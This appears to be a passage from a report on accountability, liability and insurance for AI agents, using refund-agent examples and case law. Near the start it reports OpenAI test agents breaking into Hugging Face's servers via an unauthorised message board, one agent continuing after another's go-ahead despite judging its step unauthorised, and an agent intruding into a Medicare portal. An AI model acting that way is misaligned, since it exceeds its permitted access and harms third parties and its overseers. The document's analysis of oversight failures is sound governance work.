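OpenAI was the model provider, agent developer and operator when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because it had trained the model, built the agents and set the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service.

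On a strict reading of Matthias's argument, nobody was responsible. No employee ordered the break-in, and the agents used flaws nobody had known about. One agent paused after producing reasoning that its next step was unauthorised. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued. This is close to the situation Matthias imagined, since no human took part in the exchange.

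But people at OpenAI had had several chances to prevent it:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident. Its leaders did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They had the affected system repaired, and the tests resumed.
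- From 10 July, the agents worked their way into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement by 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had itself made the intrusion public.

OpenAI also had tools that it did not use. It already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though that may be optimistic because it improved its methods with the incident in mind. In a later evaluation, using the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT service made the model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of behaviour and had ways to make it much less likely, even though nobody could have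 predicted the particular break-in.

The breach is therefore mainly a case of many hands within one company. The people who saw the warning signs were not the leaders who could have stopped the tests. When one company fills every role, there are no arguments between companies, but information may still not reach the person who needs it. It is harder to judge from outside whether any individual deserves blame. Leaders who let the tests restart without knowing about the message board may have an excuse, but whoever was responsible for passing on such warnings would have a weaker one.

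When two organisations share a test, their duties can be unclear from the start. In a separate incident, OpenAI's models went further than they should have during tests at Irregular, an outside testing firm. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of tests that used the internet (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). OpenAI has since promised clearer rules with outside testers on when to stop a test and whom to notify.

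### The Medicare portal

Another of OpenAI's internal agents was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had no part in the research and did not notice the intrusion.

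Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents that the government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems | 83 |
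| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other senior officials have heard | 92 |

OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done until August. It found the incident in a review of billions of past runs. Both OpenAI and the government failed to detect the breach for the first eight weeks, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

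The agent's autonomy cannot excuse OpenAI's failure to warn the agency over the next four weeks. OpenAI knew about the incident and could have sent an email. It told reporters that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but the weakness was still there in September, and somebody else could have used it before then. A short warning in August would have let the agency fix it while OpenAI continued investigating.

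The choice of inbox is easier to defend, since security researchers use such addresses to report weaknesses. But OpenAI was also reporting an intrusion by its own agent, and should have phoned someone senior directly. Services Australia added to the delay by checking the inbox only once a day. In Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Albanese says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted its procedures "were not up to scratch", and a minister concedes the government could manage the inbox better.

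Fortune (2026) reports that after a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a wiki site, the company argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. The lack of a standard may explain uncertainty about what to publish and when, but it is a poor reason for a company whose agent has entered someone else's system to delay telling the owner.

### Assigning duties inside an organisation

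Both incidents involved duties that should have been assigned before anything went wrong. Singapore's IMDA framework for agentic AI accordingly makes human accountability one of its main themes. In its Dayos example, approving fixes and auditing the agent's work are separate duties.

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten people who oversee AI in companies that are expanding their use of agents. Nearly all wanted to begin with an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Some companies have thousands of agents because employees can now create them without writing code. An agent often runs with its creator's access rights, so a nurse with access to patient records could build an agent that reveals them to a colleague without that access. If the creator later leaves the company, nobody may know what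 the agent can reach.

Interviewees also worried about who could stop an agent. One asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" In an accompanying survey of 370 executives, 80% rated automatic blocks on rule-breaking agents as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of records that trace an agent's reasoning and sources. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and people tend to call any safeguard critical when asked. The interviews are more informative than these ratings because they describe specific problems.

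For the refund agent, the duties might look like this:

| Duty | Who has it | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Own the agent | The retailer's head of customer service | The final say over its tasks, instructions and permissions |
| Stop it | The manager on duty, day or night | A way to suspend payments without the software firm's help |
| Restart it | The head of customer service | An explanation of the fault from the engineer who fixed it |
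| Tell those affected | The retailer's privacy officer | A deadline, and direct contacts at authorities and other companies |
| Keep the records | An engineer at the software firm | Storage that the agent cannot edit |

The head of customer service, as the agent's owner, should be able to change its permissions. Someone who is accountable for the agent without that power is only there to take the blame. Each duty also needs a deputy, because an agent that runs all night will sometimes fail while its owner is asleep.

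Stopping and restarting are separate duties because they carry different risks. A needless stop delays some refunds, so the manager on duty should be free to order one on suspicion. A premature restart can repeat the harm, as it did at OpenAI after 5 July. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules address the lack of a named person that Carlucci and colleagues found in AI companies' public documents.

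The privacy officer's deadline should start when the retailer has good reason to think its agent has harmed someone, not when the retailer has finished investigating. The first message can be short, covering what the agent appears to have done, what the retailer does not yet know, and whom to call.

To trace a wrong refund, an investigator needs records of the agent's actions, the model and instructions in use, what each tool returned, and the agent's permissions at the time. The cases in *Agents of Chaos* show that the records must also include how the system verified the identity of anyone who gave the agent an instruction. Otherwise the investigator may blame the person whose name an impostor used.

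The retailer can assign these duties to its own staff. But it needs a contract to require the software firm to keep the records, or the model provider to warn it before a new version arrives.

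## Legal liability and contracts: where the cost falls first

A loss stays with whoever suffers it unless the law or a contract moves it to someone else. When the refund agent pays false claims, the retailer loses its own money and can recover it only from the claimants or from a supplier that broke a contract. When the agent emails a gift recipient's address to the buyer, the harm falls on her, and she needs a legal ground for making somebody pay. The US has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, as the law firm Dickinson Wright notes in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), so American lawyers mostly use older kinds of claim:

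| Ground | What the claimant must prove | What the agent's autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own tools and statements | The company used the agent to make the statement or the deal | Very little |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury, and a causal link between them | Nobody can foresee the particular act, though many people can foresee the kind of mistake |
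| Product liability | The agent is a product, it was defective or lacked proper warnings, and this caused the harm | The parties may disagree about whether an unexpected act is a defect |
| Computer-crime law | Usually, that the defendant entered a computer intentionally or knowingly, without permission | It may be that no human intended the entry |

### A company's own tools and statements

In law, an agent is normally a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, so an AI agent does not qualify. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company can sometimes escape liability for an employee's actions by showing that the employee was acting entirely outside the job, but this defense does not apply to an instrument.

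Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract without a human reviewing it. If the refund agent offers a customer $60 to settle a claim and she accepts, the retailer probably owes her $60.

The best-known decision on statements by AI systems is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the site stating that the airline gave no such reductions after the trip. Moffatt flew and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused it.

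Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

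The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. The firm also says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for what it does. That is right for statements and contracts but too broad for accidents, since someone hit by a falling ladder normally has to show that the person using it was careless or that the ladder was defective.

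A company that supplies an AI tool can sometimes be an agent in the legal sense, even though the tool cannot. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which employers use to screen applicants, and every application failed. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. In July 2024, a federal court in California let *Mobley v. Workday* continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the work of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025, the court let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

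The program's autonomy strengthened the claim against its supplier, because ranking and rejecting applicants is the employer's job. If the program had merely applied the employer's criteria, the decision would have remained with the employer. This theory of liability depends on discrimination laws that cover an employer's agents, so it doesn't automatically extend to a supplier whose software issues refunds.

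### Negligence and the "AI did it" defence

The elements of negligence in the table come from *Panel* (Keith, 2026), which reports on a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus. One speaker, Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency), said that lawyers would examine the company's conduct rather than treat the model as the responsible party.

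Most disputes would be about which precautions were reasonable. A well-known American test, from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) and its size (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the refund agent will leak an address and cause $100,000 of harm, so P × L is $5,000. A tool that sends email only to the address on the customer's account would cost $2,000 a year and prevent most such leaks, so the retailer would be careless not to use it. Paying an employee $25 an hour to spend 30 seconds checking each of the day's 1,000 emails would cost about $76,000 a year, so the test does not require it. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but many reason this way.

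It's usually enough for the claimant to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable. They don't have to show that anyone could have predicted the agent's exact steps. Each publicised incident makes it harder for a company to deny that such harm was foreseeable.

California has gone further with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The retailer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the agent chose to attach the order record, but it can still argue that a reasonable retailer would not have expected this, or that the software firm should have tested the new model. Defendants thus cannot rely on the conclusion that Matthias drew from machine autonomy, though they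 can still appeal to his premise that people cannot fairly be held responsible for what they could not foresee.

Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* argues that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. Under negligence, a retailer that took every precaution worth its cost would owe the gift recipient nothing if her address still leaked. Many courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a business that loses money through a supplier's agent often has to rely on its contract.

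### Product liability and the European rules

Product liability can help a victim who cannot prove carelessness, because the claim depends mainly on the product's condition. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed, and the law firm Dickinson Wright sees the ruling as part of a trend.

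The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A victim must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between the two, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and in judging this, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release.

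Victims often cannot examine the software that harmed them, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer usually has a defence if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. It cannot avoid liability merely because a defect appeared later if an update under its control caused the defect.

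The software firm would be the refund agent's manufacturer, and the model provider could be liable as the maker of a defective component. The retailer could also be liable if it substantially modified the agent, perhaps by connecting tools the firm never planned for.

But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property and data used solely for professional purposes. The retailer could not use it to recover false refunds. The gift recipient could not use it for the leak alone, though she might if the harassment caused a medically recognised psychological injury. In Europe, she would have a better claim under data protection law, which allows compensation for distress.

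The EU AI Act works differently, since it regulates how companies use AI and leaves compensation to other laws. Operators of high-risk systems must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and authorities if it appears to present a serious risk
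- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months

These duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. They would cover a screening tool like Workday's but not an ordinary refund agent, which is on neither list. The duties are still a useful guide for the retailer, and a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful operator does.

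### Hacking laws and *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American hacking law. A company suing under its provision on obtaining information must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was allowed, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as a "protected computer".

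In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an optional assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity, before and after Comet's release, to keep its agents out of the store. Perplexity also chose not to give the assistant's requests a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

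In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

The outcome depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Circuit Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for three judges that the user had, with the assistant's help. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or company, while the assistant is a tool. Access means entering the system, and only the browser on the user's own machine exchanged data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity received pictures and sent back instructions,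 which did not count as access on these facts.

Amazon replied that the assistant worked autonomously and that Perplexity's servers directed it. The court was wary of this argument because the statute is mainly criminal, and judges must read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access was illegal, users who shopped through the assistant might also be guilty of helping it.

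Smith stressed that the ruling was narrow. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as negligence, and whether a company with more control over its agent might "access" a computer through it. Amazon can still restrict agents through the terms its customers accept. The court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the underlying lawsuit was still pending.

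This reasoning favors agent developers more than operators. If the user of a tool is the one who gains access, a retailer whose agent enters another company's system looks more exposed to liability than the firm that built the agent. But Perplexity's users had asked for what the assistant did and were entering their own accounts. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no separate customer could have been the user. The difficulty in such a case is proving intent, because nobody at the company chose the target.

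Dickinson Wright reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking law, which requires a defendant to have acted "knowingly". Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging among other things that the company misrepresented how safe its products are. A consumer protection claim of this kind does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack anything.

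### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking law itself. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that their bill would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. The standards differ, according to the technology news site MeriTalk:

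| Party | When it would be liable |
|---|---|
| Operator | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking |
| Developer | It knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place |

The federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop either party from committing such offences.

A program has no state of mind, so "recklessly" presumably describes the operator's conduct. Hawley had explained it that way beforehand, saying in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users would be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. A retailer whose agent has four narrow tools would be hard to call reckless, but someone who gives an agent full control of a computer and ignores its alerts would be at much greater risk of liability.

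The standard for developers is stricter in one respect, because "had reason to know" resembles negligence, an unusually low threshold for a crime. Murphy has said that company heads could go to prison. Developers of the most capable models test them for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about it, and a trial would concern whether their safeguards were reasonable. The bill would also probably make it less important who "accessed" a computer, the point on which Amazon lost.

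It would not affect most of what can go wrong with a refund agent, because paying a false claim or emailing an address the agent was allowed to read isn't hacking.

The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026, and it had not become law when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it must be reintroduced. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in some AI laws but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents. A liability bill might suit the White House's preference better than a licensing scheme.

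Another proposal in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, has separate provisions for developers and deployers, and a section on unfair contractual limits to liability.

### What suppliers' contracts say

Suppliers can write their own rules into contracts without waiting for Congress. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement for business customers makes the customer "solely responsible" for how it uses the model's outputs and for checking that they are accurate and suitable. OpenAI promises that the service will largely match its documentation, but not that the outputs will be correct.

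OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add rules for the agentic features of its products. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give them, and is responsible for their actions. The customer must also supervise them to a degree that fits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing what they do. If an agent makes a wrong purchase, the customer has to notice it and take it up with the bank or payment company. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions an experimental OpenAI agent that reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation.

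An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal claims. In the business agreement, OpenAI and the customer each give one, but the two differ greatly in scope. OpenAI covers customers against claims that its service infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. For companies that build on its models, this extends to the outputs, but not if, for example, the customer ignored OpenAI's safety features, modified the output, or combined it with other companies' products. The customer covers OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's applications and content, or to use that breaks the agreement.

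If the software firm had built the refund agent on an OpenAI model, the agent would be such an application. Suppose the gift recipient sued OpenAI over her leaked address. OpenAI's promise wouldn't help the firm, because the claim doesn't involve intellectual property. Under its own promise, the firm could have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages.

The agreement also caps liability. In most cases, neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and neither owes anything for indirect losses such as lost profits. The main exceptions to the cap are gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees and the indemnities, so the cap does not limit what the customer owes under its broad indemnity.

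An example with invented fees shows how such caps could apply to the refund agent. The software firm pays the model provider five cents per request, or $18,250 a year. The retailer pays the firm $60,000 a year under a contract with the same kind of cap. Over a three-day weekend, a fault makes the agent pay every claimant $200, for a total of $600,000. Even if both suppliers broke their contracts, the retailer could recover at most $60,000 from the firm, and the firm at most $18,250 from the provider. The retailer would lose at least $540,000 unless customers returned the money. The retailer might recover nothing from the firm, since the suppliers could argue that they had broken no promise or that the loss was indirect.

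The retailer may not get much warning of a new model either. OpenAI's agreement requires notice only when an update materially reduces what the service can do. An update that led the model to attach whole order records to emails would probably not require notice. The customer's only remedy is to end the contract.

These are standard terms, and a large customer can often negotiate better ones. A retailer is more likely to succeed with its software firm than with a model provider. It could ask for notice before any change of model, a right to the agent's logs, and a higher liability cap for leaks of customer data. A higher cap helps only if the firm has the money or insurance to pay.

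### People outside the contract

The gift recipient never agreed to these terms, and a contract generally binds only the parties that made it. OpenAI's $18,250 cap therefore limits what it owes the software firm, but if she has a valid legal claim against OpenAI for $50,000, the cap does not reduce it. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

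Once someone has paid her, the contracts determine who repays whom. If she recovers $50,000 from the model provider, the provider may claim it from the software firm under the indemnity, and the firm may claim it from the retailer if their contract says so. But an indemnity only helps if the company that gave it can pay, so if the firm is bankrupt, the provider bears the loss.

The buyer, by contrast, accepted the retailer's terms. These might limit his claims, though consumer law restricts such limits. Amazon's terms could likewise bind its customers but not Perplexity, which may be one reason Amazon relied on the hacking law.

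The recipient is likely to turn to the retailer first, because she knows its name and it held her address. The model provider may be richer, but she would have trouble finding out which model was involved, let alone showing that it was defective. The retailer therefore tends to bear the cost first, and has little chance of passing it on under its contracts.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

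Whether this is a good result depends on what liability is for. In the 1960s, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the influential view that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and society spends as little as possible on accidents and prevention combined.

Trout (2024) uses this view in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* to argue for placing liability on the companies that train the most advanced models. He cites economic studies which find that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can also reduce harm, but less as a model becomes more autonomous or as the developer comes to know much more about it than they do. Other scholars he cites add that large developers are better able to absorb or spread the costs.

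Who should fix a flaw also depends on how many companies use the model. Suppose a model follows instructions hidden in messages from the companies' customers. The provider could fix this for $300,000, or each company could block the damage for $2,000. If 1,000 companies use the model, their separate precautions would cost $2 million, so the provider should fix it. If only 50 companies face the problem, their precautions would cost $100,000, so they should take them instead. The more widely a model is used, the more likely it is that the provider should make the fix. The fall in violations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the tests by Hong and colleagues is the kind of improvement that every company using the model gets at once.

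The argument for holding the operator liable is that many precautions depend on local facts. Only the retailer knows that its staff also refund orders by phone, and only the retailer can stop a manager from telling the agent to close every claim by Friday evening. It also decides whether to use an agent and how many requests to give it. If the provider paid for every bad refund, the retailer would have little reason to lower its limits or check its payment log.

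Trout's claim that the operator's role shrinks as agents become more autonomous is only partly right, because the payment tool enforces the $200 limit however independently the agent acts. The claim fits general-purpose agents better.

Trout proposes sole liability for developers only in catastrophes or near-catastrophes, regardless of fault and up to a cap, following the example of nuclear power. The comparison is awkward because most countries' nuclear laws hold the plant's operator liable rather than the reactor's designer. A defender could reply that nuclear operators are experts with their own engineers, while a retailer knows very little about its model. This is a fair answer for disasters that start in the model, but it doesn't justify making the provider pay for a mistaken $60 refund.

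The agent developer is easy to overlook in this debate, but it may often be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The software firm can make the delivery lookup distinguish "no answer" from "no delivery" for all its customers at once. The provider has never seen that tool, and the retailer may not be able to change it.

The law's choice of who is liable matters little when both sides know the risks and can negotiate, because they can correct it by contract. If the retailer is liable but the provider could prevent the harm more cheaply, the retailer can pay the provider to do so. This works poorly when three providers account for most deployments and offer small customers standard terms. The gift recipient also has no part in the negotiation, and the parties may ignore the recipient's losses unless the law makes one of them pay.

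Different parties can most cheaply prevent different failures of a refund agent. A workable rule would let the victim claim from the operator, whom she can identify, and let the operator recover the money from whichever supplier could have prevented the harm more cheaply. Britain's insurance rule for self-driving cars has a similar structure. Current supplier contracts largely block the operator's recovery, because a retailer that pays a victim $50,000 may find that its supplier's liability is capped at less than that, or that the supplier never promised to cover such a claim.

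## Insurability: which agent losses an insurer can carry

A retailer can insure against losses that it cannot recover from its suppliers. The insurer uses premiums from many policyholders to pay the few who have a claim that year, but this works only for certain kinds of loss.

### Six criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner listed eight criteria for an insurable risk, which Leung and colleagues condense into six:

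- *Chance*: the loss is an accident from the policyholder's point of view.
- *Measurable risk*: the insurer can estimate how often losses will occur and how much they will cost.
- *Independence*: a loss to one policyholder does not make losses to others more likely.
- *Bounded loss*: the largest possible loss has a limit.
- *Affordable premium*: some price covers the insurer's costs and still attracts customers.
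- *No intentional act*: the policyholder neither causes the loss on purpose nor becomes careless because an insurer will pay (moral hazard).

The refund agent's everyday mistakes fail the first test because they are too predictable. Without human review, nine harmful decisions a day at $80 each cost the retailer about $263,000 a year. An insurer would have to charge that much plus its own expenses, so the retailer would do better to treat these mistakes as a running cost. A fault that makes the agent pay every claimant $200 over a three-day weekend suits insurance better, since it could cost $600,000 but may never happen. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears, leaves the cost of the small mistakes with the retailer.

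Trout and colleagues report that incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over that period, though they warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But the worst incidents became more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Past claims are a poor guide to either trend because a new model can restart the count used in the 3/n bound.

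The payment tool limits refund losses to $200,000 a day, but nothing comparable limits the harm from a leaked address. The insurer can cap what it pays on each policy and leave the rest of the loss with the retailer. That cap protects an insurer much less if it has sold thousands of policies and receives claims on all of them at once.

An insurer that cannot tell careful retailers from careless ones will have trouble setting a price. A premium based on the average risk will seem too high to careful retailers, who may stay away and leave the insurer with the worst risks. This is called adverse selection.

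Intent is usually easier to judge. The manager who told the agent to close every claim by Friday wanted to clear a backlog, so the false payments were probably accidental. An insurer could argue otherwise if the manager had given the same order every month and seen that it led to false payments.

Leung and colleagues rate several AI losses against the criteria:

| Loss | Chance | Measurable | Independent | Bounded | Affordable | Not intentional |
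|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system invents information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system makes biased decisions | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Employees use AI without permission | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| A company misleads investors about its AI | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A major provider's model fails | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

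The first and last rows can describe the same type of event, such as an agent inventing a refund rule. The loss is independent of other retailers' losses if one retailer's muddled instructions caused it, but correlated with them if a new version of a model led thousands of agents to invent rules. An insurer therefore needs to know the cause of a loss as well as its type.

### Silent, affirmative and excluded coverage

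*Silent coverage* is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI. *Affirmative coverage* expressly includes AI losses, and an exclusion removes them from cover. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk falls under silent coverage, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Silent coverage exists because insurers word many policies broadly. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that general liability insurance covers "occurrences" and directors' insurance covers "wrongful acts", so both can cover new causes of harm until the insurer adds an exclusion. If an AI transcription tool malfunctions and a patient gets the wrong dose, the patient still has an ordinary malpractice claim.

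The refund agent's losses fit less neatly into existing policies. The retailer's crime policy might cover false refunds, but the insurer could object that nobody stole the money, since the retailer's own system paid it out. The retailer's cyber policy might cover the leaked address, but the insurer could object that nobody broke in. The retailer would learn whether it was covered only after a loss. The insurer has charged nothing for the risk and does not know how large its exposure is.

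Insurers had the same trouble with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware of 2017 caused losses under policies written without considering such attacks, Lloyd's pressed its insurers to state by 2020 whether their property policies covered cyberattacks. Insurers are now responding to AI in a similar way, with some adding exclusions and others selling new cover.

### The American exclusions of January 2026

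Many US insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk company unconnected with the standards body ISO. In January 2026, it introduced three optional exclusions, whose wording PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces:

| Form | Part of the insurance | Harm it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" |
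| CG 40 48 | General liability | "Personal and advertising injury" only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Each exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text or code. The model behind the refund agent fits this definition, but general liability insurance would not have covered the false refunds even without the exclusions, because the refunds injured nobody and damaged no property. The exclusions matter more for the leaked address, since "personal and advertising injury" usually includes publishing private material. They matter most for an agent that controls a warehouse robot.

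Some insurers have gone further. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for directors' and professional liability policies, removes claims attributable to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, this could include AI used by a supplier or a criminal. An exclusion this broad may be hard to enforce. National Law Review points out that a definition of AI wide enough to include predictive text lets policyholders argue that it is ambiguous, and courts read ambiguous terms in the policyholder's favour.

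It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed with regulators in 49 states by mid-2026. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, write that most large insurers have adopted the standard wording or something broader. That is probably an overstatement, since a filing lets an insurer use a form but does not add it to any policy. AIG, for example, told reporters that it adopts the standard forms automatically. In July, even the Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions did not know how many insurers were using them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

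Verisk is considering a further exclusion for agentic AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Marsh negotiates for policyholders, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad.

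### Insurance that names AI

The oldest affirmative product, Munich Re's aiSure, dates from 2018. A company that sells an AI system guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Newer policies cover liability for agents' mistakes. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, offers up to $50 million. Those limits are ample for the retailer, but they are tiny compared with the potential liabilities of the largest AI developers, which specialist insurers put in the tens or hundreds of billions.

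Cowbell, which insures smaller American businesses, has announced a policy that suits the refund agent better than most. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy will be available from 1 January 2027 and will apply to an "AI Incident", such as an agent acting outside its authority or without a required approval. It may cover the cost of investigating and containing the incident, third-party claims, and money the business cannot recover after manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures.

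If hidden text made the refund agent pay a fraudster, the loss would fit the description well. A customer who lies about a missing parcel is a harder case, because the agent may have stayed within its authority and followed every rule. The retailer would have to argue that a lie counts as manipulation, and whether it does would depend on the policy's full wording.

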